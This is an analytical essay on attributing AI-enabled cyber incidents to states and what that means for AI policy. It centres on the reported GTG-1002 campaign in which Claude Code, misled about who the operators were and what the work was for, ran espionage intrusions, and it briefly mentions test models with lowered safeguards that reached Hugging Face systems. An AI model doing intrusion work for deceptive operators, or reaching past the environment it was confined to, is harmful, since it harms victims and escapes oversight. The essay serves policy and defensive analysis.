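# Blaming foreign states for AI incidents, and what it does to AI policy

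## The 2025 Claude Code espionage case and the question it raises

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on organisations around the world. "State-sponsored" means that a government directed, paid or knowingly supported the group, which is a stronger claim than saying its members worked from China. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. The case soon came up at a congressional hearing, and writers on security and AI policy have argued over its lessons since. Much of that argument is about who was to blame, because people who disagree about the culprit also tend to disagree about what governments should do next.

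### What Anthropic reported

Nearly all public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a shorter announcement the company published under the same title on 13 November. Anthropic made the tool, investigated its misuse and had a reputation to protect, so its claims are an interested party's account.

Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude, noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. (Attribution is the judgement that a particular person, group or state carried out an intrusion.) The team called the group GTG-1002,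 where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors it observes abusing AI.

The group targeted about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported as many as four and said the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government was not among the victims, but would not say whether any part of it had been targeted. The company did not name the victims, and outside specialists soon complained that it had published too little for anyone else to check its claims.

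The product was Claude Code, an AI coding agent, meaning a system that writes and runs code and uses software tools over many steps with little human direction. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent takes an action, such as running a program, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until the job is done or a person has to make a decision. The computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many programmers use Claude Code every day, and that many of the tasks in an intrusion are similar enough to programming that the same tool can do them. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, Claude Code can only read files by default and needs the user's approval before it edits them or runs commands. This check protects users from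 the agent's mistakes but does little to stop a user who is carrying out an attack.

*Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that Claude Code could not have run the campaign on its own. People chose the targets and built the software that coordinated the agents. They also lied about who they were and what the work was for, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. The agents then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in where they could, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

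After that, the human operators mostly supervised. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to move from surveying a system to attacking it, or which data to take. In one of its examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes; in another, the agent worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Journal that the human contribution consisted of remarks like "Yes, continue" and "Claude, are you sure?"

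Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, and it published no formula. It is unclear how the estimate accounts for picking thirty targets and building the coordinating software, which were large jobs that people did. The shorter announcement applies the same percentage to "the campaign", which is a bigger claim than one about tactical work.

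Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Some of the passwords it listed did not work, and some of its claimed discoveries were public information. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray suggested that these errors may also explain why so few of the thirty or so attempts succeeded.

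### Four explanations of the same facts

None of this settles what *caused* the incident in the sense that matters for policy. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people in politics compete to get their own account of a problem's cause accepted, because that account determines who has to change and who has to pay. A textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, lists Stone's four types of cause. Accidental causes are matters of fate, such as a hurricane. Intentional causes involve someone who knowingly did harm. Mechanical causes involve someone who carries out their will through an instrument or a subordinate. Inadvertent causes are deliberate acts with harmful effects that nobody wanted, often through carelessness.

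At least four causal stories fit the GTG-1002 campaign.

**A hostile state attacked.** The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* presents the case this way in its title. Published the week after the announcement, it warned that democratic nations were "dangerously unprepared". It also repeated a figure of thousands of actions per second, although Anthropic had already corrected its own version of that figure to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, published in January 2026, says that China has many state-affiliated hacking groups that operate much like businesses, breaking into organisations in bulk and selling what they steal to government and commercial customers. A campaign against thirty targets at once fits that model well.

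If the state is the cause, the natural remedies are for other governments to accuse it in public, impose sanctions, deny it technology or try to stay ahead of it. But little about the method was peculiar to China, and pressure on Beijing would do nothing about others who used it. The Just Security article itself noted that Russian criminals, North Korean cryptocurrency thieves or Iranian hackers could do the same with an advanced model and freely available tools. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of actor it investigated, down to lone individuals.

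**A product's safeguards failed.** Claude Code bluntly refused when Murray asked it for a hacking program. GTG-1002 got around the same safeguards for long enough to start its campaign, and Anthropic caught the activity only because it went on for so long. Anthropic then widened its detection, improved the classifiers that flag suspicious use and began work on early-warning systems, which suggests it saw room for improvement.

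Here the remedies apply to the developer: stricter testing of safeguards, closer monitoring of customers, a duty to report incidents, and an outside investigation when something goes wrong. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) proposed an AI Security Review Board with the power to compel evidence. The proposal is modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company representatives that the Trump administration dissolved in early 2025. That board had investigated a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers got into Microsoft's cloud and read US government email. It blamed both the hackers and Microsoft, citing "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft accepted responsibility.

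Anthropic can fairly point out that it could see the misuse because the group was using a model that runs on Anthropic's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no developer watching. Stricter monitoring duties for companies like Anthropic could push some attackers towards such models, though the attackers in this case evidently preferred Claude.

**The victims had poor defences.** The IAPS memo stressed that AI let the attackers exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched software and default passwords, at greater scale, and that robust security still works. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) took much the same view of the AI-enabled campaigns observed so far. If this explanation is right, the money should go to basic security, above all for hospitals, schools and small businesses that cannot afford good protection, and to defensive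 uses of AI.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The same IAPS memo describes the targets as "well-defended", and since Anthropic named no victims, outsiders cannot inspect their defences. Still, the explanation is easy to overlook when a foreign culprit is available. Egan and Nie recalled Australia's first online census, in 2016, which crashed within hours. Officials and the public speculated about sophisticated espionage by a foreign state. After months of work, investigators found that poor implementation had left the system open to an amateur attack, that nobody had stolen any data and that no foreign adversary was involved.

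Anthropic itself raised the possibility that a developer had released a capability too early, asking why anyone should continue to develop and release models that attackers can misuse on this scale. It answered that the abilities that helped GTG-1002 also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and that its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the campaign. Anthropic sells Claude and would probably give that answer whether or not it was true, but others share the reasoning. IAPS recommended differential access, which means giving defenders advanced capabilities on better terms than everyone else.

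Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its new Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave it only to a few dozen security vendors and technology companies and to the US government, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of that programme, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk cyber uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to security professionals they have vetted. The same remedy would have been harder to apply to Claude Code in 2025, because its usefulness to spies came from ordinary programming skill, which Anthropic could not have withheld without withholding the product.

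In Stone's terms, the hostile state's attack is an intentional cause, and to a small degree a mechanical one, because the attackers acted through a machine. The failed safeguards, weak defences and early release are all inadvertent causes. An intentional cause is easier to tell as a story, and some record-keeping favours it. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code for Autonomous Cyber Espionage*, lists the developer, the users and the harmed parties separately. But its automatic classification has one field for the main cause, marked "human", and one for intent, marked "intentional".

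Who gets blamed can matter even when no foreign state is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several of its models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press coverage described them as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski objected that this framing shifted responsibility away from the people who had lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment.

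The four stories about GTG-1002 could all be true. Shanto Iyengar's *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), a study of attitudes toward poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, distinguishes causal responsibility, which concerns where a problem came from, from treatment responsibility, which concerns who should relieve it. Someone can hold Beijing responsible for the espionage and still expect Anthropic, or Congress, to prevent the next case.

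### Export controls, safety regulation and racing

Export controls are legal limits on supplying goods, software or access to foreign countries or nationals. In AI they began with hardware, because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run their models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that the United States requires a licence to export such chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to an office elsewhere. More recently, the United States has extended the controls to models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly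 tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

Safety regulation consists of binding duties on domestic AI developers, such as testing, incident reporting, outside audits or limits on release. A company's voluntary promises do not count. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, while safety regulation governs how a developer builds and releases it for all its customers. Of the two, only safety regulation reaches an American criminal with a Claude account. An export control can still have some of the effects of a safety rule. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a way around a model's safety guardrails reportedly triggered the June order, and that Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

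Racing means speeding up AI development, or refusing limits on it, to stay ahead of a rival. A government can race by paying for data centres or repealing rules, and a company by shortening its tests. For example, the Just Security article said the Trump administration had sought to reduce AI safety requirements so that the United States would keep its advantage over China. That effort came before the Claude Code disclosure had much time to affect policy. The article also argued that both countries had an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from exploiting their companies' models.

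According to the displacement argument, blaming a hostile state for an AI incident favours export controls and racing over safety regulation. Officials focus on how the country should respond to an attack and spend less time on how a company built and guarded its product. New duties on that company may then seem to help the enemy. But the incident could also increase support for safety regulation, since a foreign spy service that turns an American product against its owner's allies and customers has clearly shown the product's weaknesses. Governments may also want export controls, or dislike regulation, for reasons that predate any incident.

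The argument depends on several conditions. Someone has to trace the incident to a state and choose to name it. Officials and the public have to accept it as a threat to national security. Blaming the state has to reduce the blame on the developer, at least in part, and it has to push leaders towards export controls or racing that they would not have pursued otherwise. Finally, leaders have to adopt those policies instead of safety rules, though a government could in principle adopt both. The question is how many of these conditions are met, and whether blaming a foreign state changes what governments ask of the companies that build AI.

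## How an intrusion is traced to a state

Investigators trace an intrusion in steps. They may find the machine an attack came from, then the person who operated it, then the organisation that person works for, and finally the government that directs or pays the organisation. Many investigations stop partway. An attack from a server in Hong Kong, for instance, could be the work of anyone able to rent one there.

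*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, traced a series of breaches to the Chinese military. Hartley noticed that someone with the handle "cpyy" was involved in the breaches, and registration data connected the handle to a person named Chen Ping. Chen had an online photo album with a folder called "office", and details in the pictures led Hartley to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Because the unit belongs to the military, Hartley needed little further evidence to link the breaches to the Chinese government. If Chen had worked for a private contractor, Hartley would have needed separate evidence that the state had ordered or paid for the work.

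Rid and Buchanan divide the analysis into three levels. At the tactical level, technicians work out how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, analysts combine the technical findings with other information and develop competing hypotheses about what kind of attacker would run such an operation. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible, why, and how to respond. Uncertainty usually grows from each level to the next. Analysts can establish from log files how an intruder got in, but they can rarely determine the motive that way, so more technical detail doesn't necessarily make the final judgment more certain.

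Bias can lead investigators to blame a state without evidence that it was involved. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to a few Saudi Shia activists and then assume that Iran gave the orders.

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic named no government sponsor for an espionage operation it calls GTG-10007. It traced the operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at a Chinese security company. The group collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign spy service. Anthropic did name a sponsor for GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 campaign, but it named no person or organisation.

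### Clues and how to fake them

An investigation often starts with indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses or file signatures that others can use to check whether they were attacked. Investigators can then look for the same traces in older cases. Attackers reuse servers and domain names to save money and effort, so a server that appears in two operations may connect them. But attackers can also rent servers under false names, hijack strangers' computers, or break into a known group's servers and attack from there.

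An intruder's tools are evidence in much the same way. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that hardly anyone else had. Shared code is better evidence when it is rare, but only until it leaks or someone copies it, because code that any hacker can download is nearly useless for this purpose.

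Investigators often look at an intruder's working hours and language, although Rid and Buchanan consider both fairly easy to fake. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Because the Careto malware contained Spanish slang, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, suspected that native Spanish speakers had written it. An intruder could fake such evidence by working another country's office hours or inserting its slang.

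The choice of targets is harder to fake, because an attacker would have to spend effort on victims it does not want. The theft of diplomatic papers suggests a spy service rather than criminals, who are more likely to take credit card numbers. But several governments may want the same papers, and a freelancer may steal them before looking for a buyer.

Human sources and intercepted messages matter most for the last link, since they may reveal who gave an order. In the Moonlight Maze case, discovered in 1998, foreign spies had broken into the Pentagon, NASA and American universities. Besides digital traces, military analysts used informants, intercepted communications and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. That let them attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. However, sources can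 lie, and agencies seldom publish this kind of evidence for fear of losing their sources, so outsiders have to take the agencies' word for it.

The best-known case of forged evidence is Olympic Destroyer, malware that knocked out Wi-Fi, the official website and ticketing around the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its code resembled the tools of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and some resembled those of Chinese groups. The most striking clue was a "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program to describe how it was built. This record exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. Kaspersky's researchers then found that it described older tools than the ones that had really built Olympic Destroyer, which showed that somebody had copied it in. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged officers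 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack.

Such an operation is called a false flag. This one failed because the forger got a detail wrong. With a better forgery, the exact match would have been strong evidence against North Korea.

### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence agencies distinguish likelihood from confidence. Under their analytic standards, "very likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 95 percent. "High confidence" describes the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgement, and has no fixed percentage. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The agencies warn that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

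Private companies don't have to follow these standards, and two companies may not mean the same thing by "high confidence". It also matters which claim the confidence applies to. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender had medium confidence that a group it calls SilkParasite is a "China-nexus actor". A nexus is a connection of some kind, so the word could cover an intelligence officer or a contractor. Anthropic's phrase for GTG-1002, "Chinese state-sponsored", is a much stronger claim.

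A small calculation shows how far one clue can carry an investigator. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that country A carried out an intrusion, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then discover that the operators kept office hours in A's time zone and took one of its holidays off. If A did it, the investigators would expect to see this pattern 80 percent of the time. If someone else did it, they would expect to see it by coincidence 4 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says to multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

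1/4 × 20 = 5, or odds of 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83 percent.

The possibility of a false flag weakens this evidence. If there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker other than A would deliberately copy A's working day, the chance of seeing the pattern when A is innocent rises from 4 percent to 23.2 percent (20 percent, plus 4 percent of the remaining 80 percent). The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 3.4, and the probability that A did it drops from 83 percent to 46 percent. If the chance of a forgery is only 1 percent, the ratio is about 16 and the probability is 80 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how common forgeries are, which nobody knows because the good ones go undetected.

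More clues of the same sort may not help. Suppose the investigators also find comments in A's language, with the same probabilities as before. If they treat the two clues as independent and ignore forgery, the combined ratio is 400 and the probability that A is guilty is 99 percent. But a forger who copies the hours would probably plant the comments too. If there is a 20 percent chance of a forger who always does both, the combined ratio is only about 3.2 and the probability is 44 percent. Evidence that a forger could not easily plant, such as an intercepted order, would help more.

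### What different investigators can see

The victim of an intrusion has its own log files, any malware the attacker left behind, and the addresses of the machines that connected to its network. It may not know that the same attacker was also breaking into other organizations, such as a bank or a ministry, that week.

A model developer can see which accounts an attacker used, what instructions they gave and when they worked, across all the targets. The instructions are unusually good evidence because an attacker has to explain to the model what to do next. But a developer can't see what the attacker does outside its product, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude. It found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams, which would fit a large organisation with a division of labour, but also criminals who break into networks and sell the access.

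An account can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who collected other people's API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid AI service. The hacktivist rotated through the stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A developer or government that looked only at the account holder would have blamed a victim.

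An intelligence agency can combine these records with informants and intercepts, as the Moonlight Maze investigators did. For this reason, Rid and Buchanan argued that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. AI developers now have a kind of evidence that no spy agency had in 2014, but it is mostly about the operators and what they did, and is less useful for showing who paid them.

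### The evidence against GTG-1002

Anthropic's full report on the 2025 campaign stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It gave no evidence for this and no level of confidence, though the phrase "high confidence" appeared in the shorter announcement. Anthropic's Jacob Klein offered some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that there was other evidence he could not share.

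For the reasons already given, the working hours are weak evidence, and they would fit a private contractor as well as a ministry. The targets are somewhat better evidence, although many governments would like to read the files of technology companies and foreign agencies. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence if it involved a server that only one Chinese group had ever used, but very weak if it involved an address at a popular hosting company. Anthropic did not publish enough detail for an outsider to judge how strong it is.

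Critics immediately pointed out what Anthropic's report lacked. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise and nothing that defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a security consultant who said the report lacked even an "attribution hint" and rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the finding, but added that this did not make the finding wrong.

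Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about defence, at least for the organisations that received the indicators, but a poor answer to the doubts about attribution. If Anthropic had published the addresses, other security companies could have compared them with Chinese groups they already tracked and said publicly whether they agreed.

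The indicators might have been of little use, though. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and the signature of a program that thousands of legitimate testers use doesn't identify the attacker. Beaumont himself said that defenders could already detect the techniques. The accounts and prompts probably held more valuable evidence, and Anthropic could have described more of it without publishing any addresses.

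No government or other company is known to have published independent evidence for the attribution since, though American politicians have repeated it. On 26 November 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) cited Anthropic's high-confidence assessment, and on 2 December the senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) cited Anthropic's report in a letter to the National Cyber Director. Officials may have had classified evidence of their own, but both documents cite Anthropic as the source, so they do not independently confirm the attribution.

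Some later descriptions are more cautious. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, refers to a "likely China nexus". In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The company did not say it had changed its mind, and the softer wording may just be a writer's habit, but it is a different claim from the one Congress heard about.

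The hackers' motive for using an American model was also unclear. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with its own private models would be unlikely to pick an American one whose developer was watching. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code worked well and the group thought it could get away with using it. Chinese-speaking operators kept using Claude in 2026, after the first disclosure had made the risk obvious, which makes this explanation more likely.

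The public evidence makes it plausible, and perhaps likely, that the operators were in China. The claim that the Chinese state sponsored them rests mainly on trust in Anthropic. That trust has some basis, since the company had private logs and worked with the authorities, but outsiders cannot check the claim themselves.

### Does AI make attribution harder?

AI clearly makes intrusions harder to trace in some ways. Investigators once ruled out most suspects by asking who had the skill. Stuxnet required such rare knowledge of Iran's centrifuges that few governments, and probably no private group, could have built and tested it. Anthropic now says that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because a lone hacker with an AI agent can do work that used to take a skilled team. Stuxnet would still be hard to copy, but most espionage requires much less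 expertise.

Personal style is also disappearing. SilkParasite, the group in Uren's article, had seven families of remote-access malware in several programming languages, and five of them were new to researchers. Two had the same overall design, even though they were written in different languages (Go and C++) and their code was structured differently. Bitdefender suspected that the group had written one specification and had an AI tool build it twice. Rewriting a program used to take a lot of work, which is why shared code was a good clue. If rewriting is easy, a group can have new tools for every operation. Bitdefender still spotted the common design, but it conceded that this was not conclusive.

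Working hours may also become less useful as evidence. The GTG-10007 operators' agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away. Someone still has to start the agents and read the results, so the logs may still contain a pattern of human working hours, but a victim who sees only the attack traffic could miss it.

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that operations using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind those models do not report criminal misuse. Lee works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In July 2026 a tool with up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems and took over at least 85 accounts. The Israeli security company Dream analysed the attack but could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital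 ministry confirmed an intrusion but did not name a culprit. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 also could not always identify the model behind attacks by Chinese state-affiliated groups, according to *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle.

When attackers use an open model, investigators lose access to the developer's logs, and identifying the model would not identify the attacker. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google has found China-linked hackers installing open models on cloud networks they had already broken into. The victim is then billed for the computing.

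Lee is right about the lost logs, but investigators can also use the large amount of writing that AI agents produce. Agents need notes, instructions and records of earlier sessions to carry on with a long job, and their operators sometimes leave all of these where strangers can find them.

In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found an open folder of 2,431 files on a machine in Hong Kong, including attack scripts, victims' source code and the attackers' logs. According to Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), the researchers began with servers that another company had connected to malware called TencShell. They searched the internet for machines that gave the same distinctive response and found 13, all in Hong Kong, one of which held the folder. The attack notes were in Simplified Chinese. The attackers had broken into government systems in Thailand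 and Afghanistan and into two Taiwanese companies, and had prepared fake copies of two American local government websites.

According to the logs, Claude Code ran the commands while a DeepSeek model did the reasoning. When the work is split this way, the coding agent's developer may never see the prompts that reveal an attacker's goal. Anyone who found the folder could read the records.

Hunt.io published server addresses and file signatures so that others could check its work. It attributed the campaign only to suspected Chinese operators and declined to name a group. It called its clues "consistent with China-based threat actor activity", which means they would be unsurprising if the attackers were in China but doesn't address how likely they would be if the attackers were elsewhere. Anyone can rent servers in Hong Kong, and a forger could write notes in Chinese. But faking thousands of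 working files and several real break-ins would take a lot of work, so a false flag seems unlikely here. Hunt.io published far more evidence than Anthropic had and made a much weaker claim, though it sells the search tool it used and so has a reason to advertise a discovery.

SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) is a short summary of the findings, but its headline is less cautious because it drops "suspected."

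Such discoveries are no longer rare. In April 2026, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described an open server whose owner had used Claude Code in a campaign with more than 900 successful break-ins. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker's files because the attacker's AI agent had started a file server in its home directory, exposing everything there. In September, Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) reported a separate campaign and identified its operator only as a Chinese speaker.

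These cases are a biased sample, because researchers find the servers that careless people leave open. A disciplined group like SilkParasite changes its servers and tools regularly and leaves less evidence. AI therefore probably makes careless operators easier to trace and careful ones harder. Spy services have the most reason to be careful and can afford to run their own models where no developer can monitor them, so tracing may suffer most in the cases where governments most want an answer.

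Investigators still rely largely on older methods to link an organisation to a government. Lee writes that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay service that a Chinese contractor group had used against American agencies. Investigators connected the group, which had been active since May 2018, to a company in Nanjing, and the company to clients that included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. People had built the scanner years before AI agents could do the job, so a model developer's logs could have played little part in the case.

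## Why a culprit is named in public, or left unnamed

In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen security-clearance records on 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. The closest it came to accusing China was when James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Eichensehr (2020) notes in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that the government never formally blamed China, although the security company CrowdStrike did.

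Public attribution is the decision to announce who carried out an intrusion, which is separate from working out who did it. The American, British, French and Dutch governments all describe it as a political decision. Eichensehr mostly agrees that a state may choose to keep quiet, but argues that a state that accuses another should have to back up the accusation. The displacement argument also depends on this decision, because voters and most legislators cannot react to a culprit they don't know about.

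### What governments gain

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out a framework for deciding whether to name a culprit. A government should first know what it wants to achieve, and then consider four things that can help or hinder it: its intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation, and what it can do after the announcement.

Officials most often cite deterrence as the goal of naming a culprit, but the evidence that naming deters is poor. After American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, US sources said that the Chinese military had greatly reduced its theft of trade secrets. But in December 2018 prosecutors charged hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a campaign of theft that had begun in 2014, so some of the work may have moved to another agency. Egloff and Smeets also cite a Columbia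 University study of nine hacking groups whose operations had been exposed, which concluded that exposure had "unequivocally failed" to deter them. The groups did pause their operations, presumably to replace tools and servers. Egloff and Smeets call this kind of disruption friction, and it is a more realistic goal than deterrence.

Charges may work better on individuals than on governments. A hacker indicted by the United States risks arrest in any country that would extradite them. Eichensehr points out that this risk matters more to a Russian who likes to holiday in Western Europe than to a North Korean, and will not change the behaviour of someone who hacks under coercion.

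An accusation can also bring allies together. In February 2020 the United States, Britain, Georgia and other countries blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on Georgian websites and television channels. Britain said it was at least 95 percent certain. The accusing states published no evidence, so the accusation was persuasive largely because many countries made it.

Some responses require a named culprit. Under international law, a state that has suffered an unlawful act may take countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. The injured state could identify the culprit privately and retaliate, but other countries might then think it had started the quarrel. Sanctions and indictments also need a target. In American law, a charge of economic espionage requires the involvement of a foreign government, and Eichensehr (2021) argues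 in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that attributing an attack to a state can strengthen the executive's authority to act against foreign hackers.

Naming a state can help defenders as well. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that network administrators have far more flaws than they have time to fix, but move quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using a particular one. Egloff and Smeets observe that a well-publicised case can also help an agency defend its budget or expand its responsibilities.

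Publicly naming a culprit does not always help the victims. The United States and its allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malware that cost some companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers then refused to pay some of those companies, citing war exclusions in their policies.

### What governments lose

An accusation reveals some of what the accuser can see. The hackers may then change their tools or go quiet, and an allied agency watching the same group may lose sight of it. Egloff and Smeets add that an agency may also learn a lot by watching hackers scramble to clean up, but that this takes careful preparation.

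Diplomacy can give a government reason to name a culprit or to stay quiet. The United States unsealed the 2014 charges while preparing for a summit with China, and this moved hacking up the agenda. At another time, the same announcement could have wrecked the talks. A government that publicly accuses another also comes under pressure to act, so it may prefer a private warning if it has no good response. The Obama administration reportedly warned Russia privately in August and September 2016, before publicly blaming it in October for hacking the Democratic National Committee.

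Espionage is awkward to condemn because nearly every government does it. A state that wants an accusation to establish rules of behaviour would do better to condemn something it is willing to give up itself, such as peacetime attacks on power grids. Publicity may also encourage other states to copy the behaviour. Egloff and Smeets mention the view that Iran expanded its online influence operations partly because it saw how much attention Russia's received.

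They apply their framework to a case in which naming the culprit had unusually minor drawbacks. On 13 April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence officers, acting on a British tip, caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch expelled the men but did not hold a press conference until 4 October, when they displayed copies of the men's passports, photographs of the equipment, and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to the airport in Moscow.

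The Dutch had excellent evidence, and because it came from an arrest, publishing it revealed almost nothing about their intelligence methods. Going public would have been much harder if they had learned of the plot by hacking Russian computers. Nothing leaked for almost six months, so they could choose when to announce it and coordinate with Britain, where Russian agents had been accused of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal that March. The hack had failed and was ordinary political espionage. Egloff and Smeets conclude that the case was a weak one for setting rules, but that publicizing it made sense as a way to disrupt Russian operations.

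A government had much less to gain from publicly naming a culprit in the GTG-1002 campaign. The campaign was espionage, and the group used mostly open-source tools, so exposing its methods would have done it little harm. The US government also had less need to speak publicly once Anthropic had done so.

### When a victim should stay silent

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas, Forrest and Axelrod, 2017) models the choice as a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. Much depends on whether the attacker is "vulnerable", meaning that blame would hurt it, for example because the victim could retaliate or because the exposure might come at an embarrassing time.

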